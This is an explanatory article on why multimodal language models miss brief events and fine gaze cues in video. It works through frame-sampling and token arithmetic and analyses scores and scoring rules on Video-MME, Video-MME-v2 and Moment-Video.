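# Why multimodal language models struggle to locate events in long videos and to read social cues such as gaze

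## How a video reaches a language model

A multimodal language model takes images or video frames as input as well as text. Well-known examples are Google's Gemini, OpenAI's GPT models and Alibaba's Qwen-VL series. People use them to search recordings, summarise lectures and answer questions about footage, and the stronger ones answer most questions correctly on general tests of video understanding such as Video-MME. They do much worse when an answer depends on the exact time of an event or on a small detail such as the direction of a person's eyes. *Molmo2* (Clark, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which introduces a family of open video models, lists Gemini 3 Pro at 88.6% on Video-MME. When asked to mark when and where things appear in a video, Gemini 3 Pro scored 20.0 out of 100 on F1, a measure that penalises both missed targets and false ones, even after the researchers had tuned the prompts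 and tried two answer formats.

The first of these skills is called temporal grounding. Given a description or a question, the model returns the start and end times of the matching part of the video. *A Survey on Video Temporal Grounding with Multimodal Large Language Model* (Wu, Liu et al., 2025) gives the example query "person tidy up the floor", for which the correct output is 34.6 to 54.0 seconds. In a harder version, the model must answer a question and also say when the evidence appears. Asked why a boy in green bent down on the sofa, it should reply that he wanted a closer look at the baby, and that this happens between 24.5 and 27.9 seconds. A part of the video that contains the evidence for an answer, like those 3.4 seconds, is called a key segment.

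Gaze following is the spatial counterpart of locating events in time. The task is to predict which point or object in a scene a visible person is looking at. Social gaze covers the relations between people's gazes, such as one person looking at another, two people looking at each other (mutual gaze), or several looking at the same thing (shared attention). General-purpose models can be compared with specialised gaze models, which are vision models trained only to predict gaze targets.

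Locating an event in a long video and reading a social cue such as gaze both depend on small pieces of evidence, such as a few seconds out of an hour or a few pixels out of a frame. Most of the processing before the video reaches the language model makes such evidence harder to use.

### From video file to answer

A video typically has 25 or 30 frames per second, so an hour contains around 100,000. Software first selects a small number of them. The largest number of frames a model receives from one video is its frame budget. For example, Clark and colleagues document the whole process for Molmo2. Their software takes two frames per second until it reaches a cap, which in their tests is 384 frames, or 192 seconds of video. For longer videos it uses uniform sampling, which spreads the 384 frames at equal intervals across the whole video regardless of the question. It always keeps the final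 frame because most video players leave that frame on the screen when playback ends.

Next, a vision encoder, a neural network that processes images, cuts each frame into small square patches, commonly 14 or 16 pixels on a side. The encoder turns each patch into a vector, a list of numbers that describes the patch and its surroundings.

A hundred frames can produce a hundred thousand patches, so a component called the connector merges them into fewer tokens, the language model's units of input. Molmo2 pools each block of 2×2 patches into one token for a still image, and each block of 3×3 for a video frame, to use fewer tokens. Many models also merge across time. In the Qwen2.5, MiMo and GLM models that *Good Memory Has ECC* (2026) examined, the software packs two neighbouring frames together and reduces their 1,196 patches to 299 tokens. Another design in the same study packs up to six frames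 together once the input passes 900 frames. An event that appears in only one of the packed frames then shares its tokens with frames that don't show it.

The model also needs information about when each frame occurs. Molmo2 writes timestamps as ordinary text between the frames, and other models encode time in other ways. If a video has subtitles, Molmo2 adds them after the frames as text with their own timestamps. Gemini adds tokens for the soundtrack. The language model reads the whole sequence together with the question and writes its answer one token at a time.

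Each step discards information, and the order matters. *Why Is Video Still So Expensive?* (Steunou, Tevissen and El Yacoubi, 2026) points out that no later stage can recover a frame that the sampler dropped.

### The frame budget

Suppose a video lasts T seconds and the model receives N frames, spaced T/N seconds apart. If an event lasts d seconds and its timing is unrelated to when the frames are sampled, the probability that at least one frame falls within it is d × N/T, up to a maximum of 1.

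Sampling 64 frames evenly from a one-hour video leaves 56 seconds between frames, so a one-second event has a 1.8% chance of appearing in the input. With 512 frames, the gap falls to 7 seconds and the chance rises to 14%.

Frame budgets of this size are common. Steunou and colleagues compare frame-selection methods against a baseline of 64 uniformly sampled frames. *OVO-S-Bench* (2026), a test of spatial reasoning over streaming video, uses 128 because that was the largest uniform budget that fitted every model tested. According to the *MOSS-VL Technical Report* (2026), the released version of MOSS-VL defaults to 256 frames, but the report's tests raise the cap to 768. *VideoNet* (2026), a study of action recognition, used the recommended setting for each model: at most 48 uniform frames for InternVL3.5, two frames per second for Qwen3-VL, and one per second for GPT and Gemini.

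Some of these habits come from work on short clips, where they do little harm. *The Visual Bottleneck* (2026) describes sampling 16 evenly spaced frames as common practice and gives the example of a 30-second video in which the action lasts 5.5 seconds. Three of the 16 frames show the action, which may be enough. In an hour-long video, 16 frames are 225 seconds apart, so an action of the same length has a 2.4% chance of appearing in any of them.

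Sparse sampling also limits how precisely a model can time an event. If a model receives 64 frames spaced 56 seconds apart and an event appears in only one, the event could have started at any point in the 56 seconds before that frame. Even a perfect model would have to guess the start time from the frames alone, but sound or subtitles may narrow it down if the event is audible or someone mentions it.

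### What more frames cost

Sending a language model one frame for every second of video uses many tokens. Google's *Media resolution* page lists 70 tokens per video frame as the default for Gemini 3 and Gemini 4, and 280 at the high setting. At one frame per second, an hour of video has 3,600 frames, or 252,000 tokens by default and 1,008,000 at high resolution. The soundtrack, at 25 tokens per second, adds another 90,000. Google's *Video understanding* guide states that a model with a million-token context window can take about three hours of video by default, or one hour at high resolution.

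| Uniform frames from one hour | Gap between frames | Chance of catching a 1-second event | Chance of catching a 10-second event | Tokens at 70 per frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 225 s | 0.4% | 4% | 1,120 |
| 64 | 56 s | 1.8% | 18% | 4,480 |
| 128 | 28 s | 3.6% | 36% | 8,960 |
| 256 | 14 s | 7% | 71% | 17,920 |
| 512 | 7 s | 14% | 100% | 35,840 |
| 768 | 4.7 s | 21% | 100% | 53,760 |
| 3,600 | 1 s | 100% | 100% | 252,000 |

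Part of a language model's computation relates every token to every other, and Steunou and colleagues note that this part grows with the square of the input length. Going from 64 frames to 3,600 multiplies the visual tokens by 56 and this part of the computation by roughly 3,000. That is why open models that run on modest hardware keep their frame caps low, and why a model's score with one frame budget is weak evidence of how it would score with another.

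Sampling one frame per second can also miss brief events. A glance that lasts a third of a second has a one-in-three chance of appearing in a frame. Google warns in its guide that fast action may lose detail at this rate.

Since September 2026, some Gemini models have been able to choose which parts of a video to load, at what frame rate, and whether to use the pictures, the sound or the transcript, instead of sampling the whole video at a fixed rate. Google calls this agentic mode (Doshi and Lučić, 2026, *Introducing agentic video understanding with Gemini*). The fixed-rate mode remains the default. On its *Understand and count tokens* page, Google estimates that a one-hour lecture that uses about 1.08 million tokens in the default mode might use about 108,000 in agentic mode. Google also reports accuracy gains of up to 7% on standard video benchmarks. Because the model's search determines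 what it receives as input, it can miss a moment by not loading that part of the video.

### The same arithmetic in space

A frame of 448×448 pixels, split into patches of 14×14 pixels, gives the encoder 32 × 32 = 1,024 patches. An eye 12 pixels wide is narrower than one patch.

A person need not be far from the camera for an eye to be only 12 pixels wide. A face is about five eyes wide, so this one would span some 60 pixels, more than an eighth of the frame's width. If the original footage was 1,920 pixels wide, the eye measured about 51 pixels before the software shrank the picture. The iris takes up roughly two-fifths of the visible eye, or about 5 pixels in the shrunken frame. A glance 30 degrees to one side moves the iris by only two or three pixels, while the head covers a dozen patches or more.

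Merging patches makes the units coarser still. With 14-pixel patches, a 2×2 merge makes each token cover a square 28 pixels wide, and the 3×3 merge that Molmo2 uses for video would make that square 42 pixels wide. The eye fills about 3% of the larger square, and the rest is cheek, brow and hair.

Higher resolution helps only if the patches do not grow with the image. OpenAI's *Image input token and cost calculator* divides a 1,024×1,024 image into 1,024 patches of 32 pixels each. The eye from the example would be 27 pixels wide in that larger image and still fit inside one patch.

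Models usually encode video frames in less spatial detail than photographs. By default, Gemini uses 1,120 tokens for a still image and 70 for a video frame. Molmo2 can cut a still image into as many as 24 overlapping crops to preserve fine detail, but it uses a single crop for each video frame, shrunk if necessary. More detail per frame also leaves room for fewer frames, so raising the tokens per frame from 70 to 280 means that only a quarter as many frames fit in the same number of tokens.

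An encoder may still preserve details of the eye. A 16-pixel patch contains 768 colour values, and MOSS-VL's encoder describes each patch with a vector of 1,152 numbers, which in principle leaves room for the position of an iris. Only tests that vary the image resolution can show whether training has taught an encoder to preserve that position.

### Where an answer can fail

An answer about a video can fail at three points:

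- The moment was not sampled, so no frame in the input shows it.
- The moment was sampled but not found: the frames are there, and the model bases its answer on others.
- The moment was found but misread.

The later sections test these in turn, because each one calls for a different remedy.

Anyone who knows the times of the frames and the event can check, without running the model, whether the frames missed the event. If no frame shows the event, a correct answer must come from the sound, the subtitles, the surrounding frames or a guess, and a better prompt will not help.

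It is harder to show that a model has missed a sampled moment, and the length of the input alone does not seem to cause such failures. Willison (2025) quotes a test from the Qwen3-VL technical report in which the testers inserted one conspicuous frame into a long video and asked the model about it. The model answered correctly every time for videos of up to 30 minutes, or 256,000 tokens, and 99.5% of the time at about two hours. This test was a favourable case because an inserted frame stands out from its neighbours, whereas the moment someone puts down a set of keys looks much like the seconds before and after it.

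In the case studies of *PerceptionComp* (2026), a benchmark of questions that combine several visual details, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 often found the right moment or type of object but then misread the scene. They confused similar objects, missed partly hidden cues or got spatial relations wrong. Their later reasoning followed coherently from the mistake, so the final answer could look well argued. The case studies don't measure how common these errors are.

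Testing a model on a full video and then on only the window that holds the evidence helps to separate failures to find the evidence from failures to read it. *VideoOdyssey* (2026), a benchmark of very long videos, shows failures of Gemini 2.5 Pro with both inputs. If the model is wrong on the full video but right on the window, it could read the evidence and the problem arose earlier. If it is wrong on both, misreading is the likelier cause. The comparison is weaker for models with a fixed frame budget, because they sample a short clip more densely. An improvement may then mean that the decisive frame has reached the model for the first time.

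*Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), a benchmark of intuitive visual reasoning, assigns a cause to each of 8,573 failures by 24 models. In images, 66% of failures were misreadings of something the picture showed, with misread orientation among the most common. In video, the largest single cause, at 28%, was missing the decisive cue. The causes depended heavily on the task and hardly at all on the model. When five or more models failed the same task, typically 80% of them failed for the same reason. A model could have missed a cue because it never received the relevant frame or because it received the frame and overlooked the cue. Telling these apart requires the list of frames that the model received.

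## What a Video-MME score shows and what it leaves out

Developers releasing a model that handles video often quote its score on Video-MME, a multiple-choice test that appeared in 2024. *Video-MME* (Fu et al., 2025) describes a set of 900 videos that run from 11 seconds to an hour. Annotators wrote three questions for each, 2,700 in all. The videos are split evenly into short (under 2 minutes), medium (4 to 15 minutes) and long (30 to 60 minutes). According to Epoch AI's *Video-MME* page, they run for about 254 hours in total, an average of 17 minutes each, and their subjects include sports competitions, film and television, knowledge clips and recordings of everyday life.

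Testers run the benchmark in two settings, with the frames alone or with subtitles or sound added. The standard prompt, printed in the supplement to *Video-MME* (2025), tells the model to reply with only the letter of the correct option, A to D. A script then picks the letter out of the reply and compares it with the key. According to *Mitigating Video Hallucinations via Attention-Guided Representation Perturbation* (2026), the official scoring program divides correct answers by answered questions, so it leaves out a reply with no usable letter instead of counting it as wrong. This hardly matters in practice, since at most one question in 2,700 was left out in that study's runs with Qwen2.5-VL models.

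### Scores since 2024

In the first round of tests, Gemini 1.5 Pro scored highest at 75%, ahead of GPT-4o at 71.9%, and every model did worse as the videos got longer. Wizwand's *Video Understanding on Video-MME Long (Accuracy w/o/w Subtitles)*, a page that collects published results, lists Gemini 1.5 Pro at 67.4% on the long videos with frames alone and 77.4% with subtitles. The three length bands have equal weight, so its average on the short and medium videos must have been about 79% without subtitles, some 11 points higher than on the long ones. With subtitles its overall score was 81.3%, and the same calculation gives a gap of about 6 points, a reduction of nearly half.

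The early decline in scores with video length is hard to interpret, because models also received sparser frames from longer videos. This would have cut the score of even a model that understood long videos well. The *Video-MME* supplement lists 8 frames per video for Video-LLaVA, 10 for GPT-4V and 384 for GPT-4o. Eight frames from an hour-long video are seven and a half minutes apart. Even Gemini 1.5 Pro, which received one frame per second for short and medium videos, received only one every two seconds for long ones, to keep the connection to Google's service stable.

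The subtitle setting had a similar flaw. The testers gave each model only the subtitles that matched the timestamps of its sampled frames, so a model with more frames also received more of the dialogue. A model with 10 frames received 10 subtitles, and a model with 384 frames could receive 384.

Scores have since risen to between 85% and just over 90%. In *Seed2.0*, ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, reports 89.5% for its own Seed2.0 Pro and 85.2% for Gemini 3 Flash, both tested with subtitles, and takes a figure of 88.4% for Gemini 3 Pro from a technical report. In June 2026 ByteDance's *Seed2.1* gave 89.2% for Seed2.1 Pro, 87.2% for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 86.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max, released in August 2026, has the highest of these recent scores, 90.4% with subtitles, according to Tabbit's summary of the official release notes.

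Differences this small mean little, because with 2,700 questions and a score near 89%, the margin of error is about 1.2 points either way. It is larger if a model tends to get all three questions on a video right or wrong together. Seed2.1 Pro and Seed2.1 Turbo, at 89.2% and 89.0%, are five or six questions apart. Gemini 3.1 Pro scores lower than its predecessor, Gemini 3 Pro, but the two figures come from different testers, so the gap may reflect how the tests were run.

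### The long videos on their own

Video-MME's 900 questions on long videos are the part that matters for long recordings, but developers seldom publish separate scores for them. The official leaderboard has separate columns for short, medium and long videos, each with and without subtitles, while ByteDance's tables have one overall figure per model. LLM Stats' *Video-MME (long, no subtitles)* had a single entry in May 2026, GPT-4.1 at 72.0%. The best long-video result in Wizwand's *SOTA Long Video Understanding benchmarks and papers with code* in June 2026 was 81.9%, from a method called AVP.

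An overall score puts only a loose limit on the long-video score. A model that scores 89.2% overall could have scored as low as 67.6% on long videos if it answered every question about short and medium videos correctly. If it scored a more plausible 93% on short videos and 91% on medium ones, its long-video score would be 83.6%.

The same models also score lower on other long-video benchmarks. Seed2.0 Pro scores 89.5% on Video-MME, but 80.3% on LongVideoBench and 76.4% on LVBench, whose videos are extremely long. The questions differ too, so length may not be the only reason. A score near 90% on Video-MME does not mean a model will do as well on hour-long recordings in general, let alone on the 100-hour livestreams that Alibaba says Qwen3.8-Max can take in.

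### Choosing an option is not finding a moment

Video-MME never requires a model to give a time. Its supplement describes a question about how a man in a video was injured. The injury appears at 3:35 and the man reappears at 27:30, and a viewer has to connect the two to choose the correct answer, D. Gemini 1.5 Pro and LLaVA-NeXT-Video both chose D, while three other models connected the man with nearby events and chose wrong options. Choosing D is decent evidence that a model linked the two events, but either model might have been unable to say that the injury happened at 3:35, and its score would have been the same.

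A wrong answer is just as hard to trace to its cause. Another question in the supplement depends on a date shown at 1:10 and mentioned in the subtitles. Video-LLaVA found the date, May 31, but assigned the event to the wrong year. Most of the other open models made their mistake when counting ten days forward from that date. Video-LLaVA made its mistake after locating and reading the evidence, but the mistake lowers its score as much as failing to receive the frame would.

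Gemini 3 Pro scores high on Video-MME but does poorly at marking when and where things appear, which shows that a model can be much better at answering questions about a video than at locating things in it. Yet ByteDance's *Seed2.1 Officially Released* (2026) presents strong results on Video-MME and LVBench as a foundation for long-video retrieval and film editing. An editor searching for a shot needs its start and end times, and a high Video-MME score doesn't show that a model can find them.

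A model can also score high on Video-MME and still perceive movement poorly. Seed2.1 Pro and Seed2.1 Turbo score almost the same on Video-MME, but on TOMATO, a benchmark of motion perception, ByteDance reports 79.5 for Pro and 56.8 for Turbo, against a human score of 95.2. Video-MME therefore hardly measures whatever Pro does better on TOMATO.

### How much of the score comes from text

A model can choose the right answer without the video. Guessing among four options gives 25% on average. A model can also use general knowledge, rule out three implausible options, or read the answer in the subtitles.

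Random guessing explains little of current scores. If a model knows the answer to a share k of the questions and picks one of the four options at random on the rest, its score is k + (1 − k)/4. A score of 89% then means k is about 85%. But this formula counts everything except a random pick as knowledge, including answers inferred from the wording of the options.

The direct check of how much a score depends on the video is a blind baseline, the model's score without the video. A second check would provide the subtitles but no frames. The official leaderboard has no column for either, so the usual evidence is the gap between scores with and without subtitles. LLM Stats lists Alibaba's Qwen3.5-122B at 87.3% with subtitles (*VideoMME w sub*) and 83.9% without (*VideoMME w/o sub*), and the smaller Qwen3.5-27B at 87.0% and 82.8%.

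These gains of three or four points do not measure the share of questions that the subtitles alone can answer, because a question that a model can answer from either the frames or the dialogue adds nothing to the gain. That share must be at least as large as the gain and may be many times larger. The 10 points that Gemini 1.5 Pro gained on long videos suggest that dialogue matters most where the frames are sparsest. The score without subtitles is therefore a better measure of how well a model sees, although it still includes whatever the model can infer from the question and the options.

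### Video-MME-v2

Video-MME-v2, a successor to Video-MME from the same group, came out in April 2026. It reports that scores on the first version were saturating while users' experience of the models lagged behind the leaderboards. The new benchmark has 800 videos and 3,200 questions, four per video. Every question has eight options, which lowers the score for random guessing to 12.5%. At least one wrong option per question fits part of the evidence but contradicts a small detail of the rest.

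The developers took two precautions to keep models from answering without using the video. They removed questions that Gemini 3 Pro could answer from the text alone, and they chose mostly new videos. More than 80% of the videos were uploaded to YouTube in 2025 or later, and the annotators removed classic films and the best-known videos of leading creators, which may have been in models' training data. The videos in the first Video-MME date from 2024 or earlier, so memorization is a greater concern there. However, the text-only filter depends on one model, and a model with different knowledge may still be able to answer some of the remaining questions without the video.

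Each group of four questions belongs to one of three levels:

- Level 1 covers finding and combining cues scattered through a video, including cues that link sound and picture.
- Level 2 adds order, movement and change over time.
- Level 3 adds reasoning about plots, the physical world and social behaviour, or about knowledge taught in the video.

### How the group scoring works

The four questions in a "capability consistency" group test one skill in different ways. For counting, they might cover the number of players in a single frame, kinds of action in a short clip, repetitions of one action across clips, and segments in the whole video. A group with N correct answers scores (N/4)², so a model that gets two of the four right scores 0.25, although its accuracy is 50%.

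The questions in a "reasoning coherence" group follow the steps of an argument. For example, if a character fakes a death, the model must identify the visible signs of death, notice the details that don't fit, infer the purpose of the deception and reach the conclusion. The same formula applies, but N counts only the correct answers before the first mistake.

| Answers in order | Accuracy | Score in a consistency group | Score in a coherence group |
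|---|---|---|---|
| right, right, wrong, wrong | 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| right, wrong, right, wrong | 50% | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| right, right, right, wrong | 75% | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| wrong, right, right, right | 75% | 0.56 | 0 |
| right, right, right, right | 100% | 1 | 1 |

Correct answers after the first error don't count, because a right conclusion from a wrong premise is probably luck. That seems fair for a chain like the faked death. It also makes the first question in a coherence group far more important than the last, since getting it wrong means no credit for the whole group.

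The developers publish plain average accuracy alongside the group score, and treat the ratio between the two as a sign of robustness. Gemini 3 Pro's ratio is 75%, and that of LLaVA-Video-7B, a small open model, is 40%. Most of this difference is arithmetic. Suppose a model gets each question right with probability p and its answers within a group are independent of one another. Its expected score in a consistency group is then

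p² + p(1 − p)/4,

and the ratio of that score to its accuracy is 0.25 + 0.75p. For Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy of 66.1% the ratio comes out at 75%. For LLaVA-Video-7B's 24.0% it comes out at 43%. A weak model gets a low ratio simply because it is weak.

The last column of the next table shows the result of applying the formula to each model's accuracy. Every group score, including the human testers', is within two points of that result.

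| Model | Frames | Group score with sound or subtitles | Group score, frames alone | Average accuracy with sound or subtitles | Group score expected from accuracy alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human testers | whole video | 90.7 | not tested | 94.9% | 91.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1 per second | 49.4 | 38.2 | 66.1% | 49.3 |
| Seed2.0 Pro | 1 per second | 43.3 | 35.2 | 60.5% | 42.6 |
| Qwen3.5-397B, reasoning | 512 | 39.1 | 30.3 | 55.9% | 37.4 |
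| GPT-5 | 50 | 37.0 | 26.4 | 55.6% | 37.1 |
| Qwen3.5-397B, reasoning | 64 | 30.6 | 20.7 | 48.9% | 30.2 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, reasoning | 64 | 26.7 | 16.3 | 45.1% | 26.5 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, reasoning | 512 | 25.1 | 14.0 | 43.4% | 25.0 |
| LLaVA-Video-7B | 64 | 9.7 | 7.2 | 24.0% | 10.3 |

The match is partly a coincidence, because the formula doesn't account for scoring stopping at the first error. Under that rule, a model that was right 66% of the time on every question would score only about 30 in coherence groups. Gemini 3 Pro scored 47.0 there, so its correct answers must have come early in the chain or clustered in the same groups. The annotators deliberately made later questions harder, which would produce some of this pattern in any model. In practice, the group score ranks models much as accuracy does, but the scores are lower.

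### Why the scores fell

Gemini 3 Pro gets about 88% of the questions right on the first Video-MME and 66% on the second. Qwen3.5-27B drops more, from 87.0% to 49.6%. These are plain accuracies, so the strict group scoring did not cause the drops.

Video length does not explain the fall, since videos in the new benchmark average 10.4 minutes against 17 in the old one. The extra options explain little by themselves, because under the guessing formula above, a model that scores 88% with four options would still score about 86% with eight. The remaining possible causes are harder tasks, more careful wrong options, newer videos, and the removal of questions that a model could answer without the video. Nobody has separated these effects, so the fall does not measure how inflated the older scores were.

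The human testers scored 90.7 with the sound on, so their score should be compared with Gemini 3 Pro's 49.4. The team that supplied the human answers had also reviewed the questions for quality and may have been more attentive than ordinary viewers, but the 41-point gap is too large for that to explain.

### Sound and subtitles

Gemini 3 Pro's score drops from 49.4 to 38.2 when it is given only the video frames, without audio. Most of the loss is at Level 1, where its score falls from 64.0 to 43.2, compared with a fall from 50.0 to 45.4 at Level 2. Level 1 scores fall more because four of the seven task types at that level depend on sound. One type requires the model to find a moment from something audible and then report what is visible at that moment, which it can't do reliably without audio.

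The "with sound or subtitles" column also combines two conditions, since Gemini 3 Pro receives the soundtrack while most open models get a transcript. The developers conclude that open models rely more heavily on text. Without sound or subtitles, Gemini 3 Pro loses 11.2 points and Qwen3.5-122B with 512 frames loses 11.1, but those points are 23% of Gemini's score and 44% of Qwen's.

According to the developers, errors at Level 1 lead to errors at Levels 2 and 3. With sound or subtitles, most models score lower at each successive level. But on frames alone, Gemini 3 Pro scored slightly higher at Level 2 (45.4) than at Level 1 (43.2), before falling to 30.2 at Level 3. Since each group of questions belongs to only one level, a lower score at Level 3 may just mean that the questions are harder. To show that one error leads to another, testers would have to check whether a model that misperceives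 a scene then reasons wrongly about the same scene.

### More frames

The results for different frame budgets are relevant to the first two ways an answer can fail, when the moment was never sampled and when it was sampled but the model missed it. In an average video of 10.4 minutes, 64 evenly spaced frames are almost 10 seconds apart and 512 frames are 1.2 seconds apart. A one-second event has a 10% chance of appearing in the 64 frames and an 82% chance of appearing in the 512.

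With subtitles, Qwen3.5-397B's score rises from 30.6 with 64 frames to 39.1 with 512. Without subtitles, it rises by a similar amount, from 20.7 to 30.3. The model can evidently use the information in the extra frames. The much smaller Qwen3.5-9B also improves without subtitles, from 13.7 to 19.5.

Qwen3.5-122B, by contrast, scores slightly lower when it receives eight times as many frames from the same video. Its score falls from 26.7 to 25.1 with subtitles and from 16.3 to 14.0 without. Qwen3.5-35B falls from 15.6 to 12.2 on frames alone. The extra frames may distract the models, or the software may shrink each frame to fit more in, which would remove small details that some questions need. The scores don't show which explanation is right, but they do show that a larger frame budget doesn't always help.

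The number of frames each model receives can also determine the order of the leaderboard. GPT-5 received 50 frames per video, or one every 12 seconds on average. It scored 37.0, well ahead of Qwen3.5-397B with 64 frames and behind the same model with 512. GPT-5's result with more frames is unknown, so its rank reflects the test conditions as much as the model. Because of restrictions on Google's interface, the testers compressed Gemini's sampled frames to 60 megabytes, which may have removed fine detail. The same caution applies to frame-selection methods tested on the first Video-MME, since their gains depend on how many frames the baseline uses.

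### Reasoning before answering

Many models have a reasoning mode in which they write out intermediate steps before answering. On Video-MME-v2, this mode usually raises scores, and usually by more with subtitles. Qwen3.5-122B with 64 frames gains 5.8 points with subtitles and 3.8 without. But the mode lowers some models' scores. Qwen3-VL-8B gains 1.5 points with subtitles but loses 0.6 without, and Kimi-VL-16B loses 3.3 in both settings and about 4 at Level 3.

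The developers suggest that text gives the reasoning a reliable basis. When the evidence is only visual, extra steps may build on a misreading instead of correcting it, as in the *PerceptionComp* case studies. The pattern has exceptions, such as Qwen3-VL-30B, which gains more from reasoning without subtitles (5.7 points) than with them (4.3). A drop of 0.6 is also too small to mean much for a single model. The losses of Kimi-VL-16B are less likely to be due to chance, and they show that a reasoning mode cannot substitute for better perception.

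### Newer results

Scores for later models are scarce, and not all of them use the same scale. A later edition of ByteDance's *Seed2.0* lists the April 2026 version of Seed2.0 Lite at 64.9 on Video-MME-v2. This is an average accuracy, since the same row gives Gemini 3 Pro 66.1 and Seed2.0 Pro 60.5, which are their average accuracies. It therefore isn't comparable with Gemini 3 Pro's group score of 49.4. On average accuracy, Seed2.0 Lite is just behind Gemini 3 Pro, and humans score 94.9. Seed2.0 Lite scores 89.0% on the first Video-MME.

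Small open models scored much lower. *MeSD* (2026), which proposes a training method for video models, tested several 7-billion-parameter models on the newer Video-MME with 64 frames and no subtitles. Qwen2.5-VL-7B had a group score of 7.9 and an average accuracy of 21.3%, which is not far above chance. The model trained with the new method reached 12.7 and 28.4%. On the first Video-MME, Qwen2.5-VL-7B answers 1,445 of the 2,700 questions correctly from frames alone, or 53.5%, which is well above chance.

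Comparisons between laboratories also need caution. In the benchmark developers' own run, Qwen2.5-VL-7B averaged 25.3%, four points above its baseline score in *MeSD*. Both runs used 64 frames and no subtitles, so the difference must come from some other part of the set-up, such as image resolution or the prompt. It is more than half the size of the 7.1-point improvement that *MeSD* reports. That improvement is still valid because the same testers produced both scores, but the improved score of 28.4% is not directly comparable with the official leaderboard.

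### What the new benchmark still leaves out

Video-MME-v2 is harder than the original Video-MME, but it doesn't test long video. About 99% of its videos last 20 minutes or less, and 53% last 10 minutes or less. Across the two versions, only the original's 300 long videos are relevant to recordings of 30 minutes or more.

A Video-MME score also does not measure temporal grounding. One Level 2 task type is called "temporal action localization", but its annotation guidelines do not require exact timestamps and recommend references to other events, such as "right after X". The model only has to choose the correct option, as with every other question.

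None of the 33 task types tests whether a model can tell where a person is looking. Level 3 includes social behaviour, with questions about people's intentions, emotions and relationships. A model may answer these by combining facial expressions, actions, tone of voice and context, so a correct answer does not show that it followed anyone's gaze.

Video-MME under-represents very brief events by design. Its guidelines for counting repeated actions exclude movements so fast that a low sampling rate would miss them. This keeps the questions fair to models that process few frames, but it removes many of the cases in which processing few frames causes errors. Another benchmark, Moment-Video, focuses on these brief events.

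## Checking whether the model received the decisive moment

*Moment-Video* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests 34 models on 1,000 questions that each depend on a brief event, such as a ball changing direction or a button flashing on a screen. One video shows lightning striking a tall tree during a storm, and the question asks how the damage happened. Seed-2.0-Pro and Kimi-2.6 answered correctly. Gemini-3.1-Pro answered that a tornado's winds caused it, and GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5-27B also attributed it to the storm. Wind is a sensible guess for a model that received the tree and the weather but not the flash. A model that received the flash but failed to use it might give the same answer, so the wrong answer alone doesn't show which of these happened.

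To find out, a tester can work through these steps:

1. Mark the start and end of every event that the answer depends on.
2. List the timestamps of the frames that the model received, and check whether any fall inside those events.
3. Look at the frames. A single frame from a half-second event may not show which way a ball went or how often it bounced.
4. Score the questions whose frames hold enough evidence separately from the rest. If the evidence is there and the answer is wrong, missing frames did not cause the error.
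5. Run the model again with more frames, with the event cut out, with the frames in random order and with no video at all.

Liu and colleagues did all of this for several models. Step 2 is impossible when a provider's software picks the frames and doesn't report which ones, as with the default settings of ByteDance's Seed models.

### Brief events and strict scoring

The videos have a median length of 8 seconds, and 79% run for less than 20 seconds. Annotators picked out a brief event, then wrote a question about it, and revised or dropped any question that a viewer could answer without seeing the event. In one game recording, a character throws three blades while an ammunition counter on the screen drops from 30 to 27. A viewer who missed the throw could have worked out the number of blades from the counter, so the annotators masked it.

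In a sample of 300 questions, 609 events were marked with their exact times. Half of the events last 0.54 seconds or less, and 87.7% last a second or less. At one frame per second, an event of median length has about an even chance of appearing in a sampled frame. Half of the questions depend on two or more events, so the model is even less likely to receive all the evidence for them.

The scoring is stricter than usual for the 236 multiple-choice questions. A model answers each question once per option, with the options reordered each time, and gets credit only if it is right every time. A model that picks the right option 80% of the time, independently on each run, would get credit for only about 41% of four-option questions. The other 764 questions are open-ended. A language model grades each answer against the reference answer without seeing the video, and its grades agreed with those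 of three human annotators about 97% of the time.

Seed-2.0-Pro scored highest, at 39.6%. Gemini-3.1-Pro and Gemini-3-Flash both scored 26.9% at one frame per second, and the best open model, Kimi-2.6, scored 24.9%. People who watched the videos got 84.3% right. That figure comes from 300 answers by 15 participants, whose scores ranged from 70% to 95%. The strict rule can't explain the whole gap, because a model that lost every multiple-choice question because of it would score only 23.6 points lower, and Seed-2.0-Pro is almost 45 points behind people. Counting is the weakest skill, with Seed-2.0-Pro getting 31% of those questions right, against 82% for people.

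### More frames per second

If missing frames cause the errors, more frames should remove them. Gemini-3.1-Pro scored 26.9% at one frame per second, 38.3% at five, 36.3% at eight and 36.6% at sixteen. Gemini-3-Flash scored 26.9%, 36.2%, 37.0% and 34.9% at the same rates. With 1,000 questions, the margin of error is about three points either way, so the small changes above five frames per second mean little. A plateau at that rate would be expected from the event lengths, because the frames are 0.2 seconds apart and a median event appears in two or three of them.

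The open models gained less. Qwen3.5-27B rose from 24.1% to 25.7% across the same range, and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B from 22.8% to 27.1%. Above one frame per second, the cap on frames also rose from 64 to 128, so their results reflect both changes. At 16 frames per second, 128 frames cover only 8 seconds, so the true rate was lower than the stated rate for about half of the videos.

To avoid the cap, Liu and colleagues compared one and eight frames per second on videos short enough to stay under it at both rates. GPT-5.4 rose from 17.1% to 31.8% on 299 videos. On 200 videos each, Qwen3.6-27B gained 7.5 points and Google's open model Gemma-4-31B gained 6. Qwen3.5-27B gained half a point and InternVL3.5-30B lost 2.5 points, both well within the margin of error for 200 videos.

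Seed-2.0-Pro's lead also depends on how the video is prepared. When the testers replaced ByteDance's own video processing with a plain sequence of at most 64 frames, taken at one per second, its score fell from 39.6% to 24.0%. That put it behind the smaller Seed-2.0-Lite (33.1%) and Seed-2.0-Mini (26.3%), whose scores barely changed.

### When the frames hold enough evidence

For each of the 300 audited questions, two annotators reviewed the question, the reference answer and the frames each model had received. They judged whether the frames showed all, part or none of what was needed to answer the question. The table combines "part" and "none".

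| Model | Frames per second | Questions with enough evidence | Right among these | Right among the rest | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1 | 65 | 38.5% | 42 of 235 | 22.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 8 | 253 | 35.6% | 8 of 47 | 32.7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 1 | 69 | 31.9% | 52 of 231 | 24.7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 8 | 291 | 31.6% | 0 of 9 | 30.7% |
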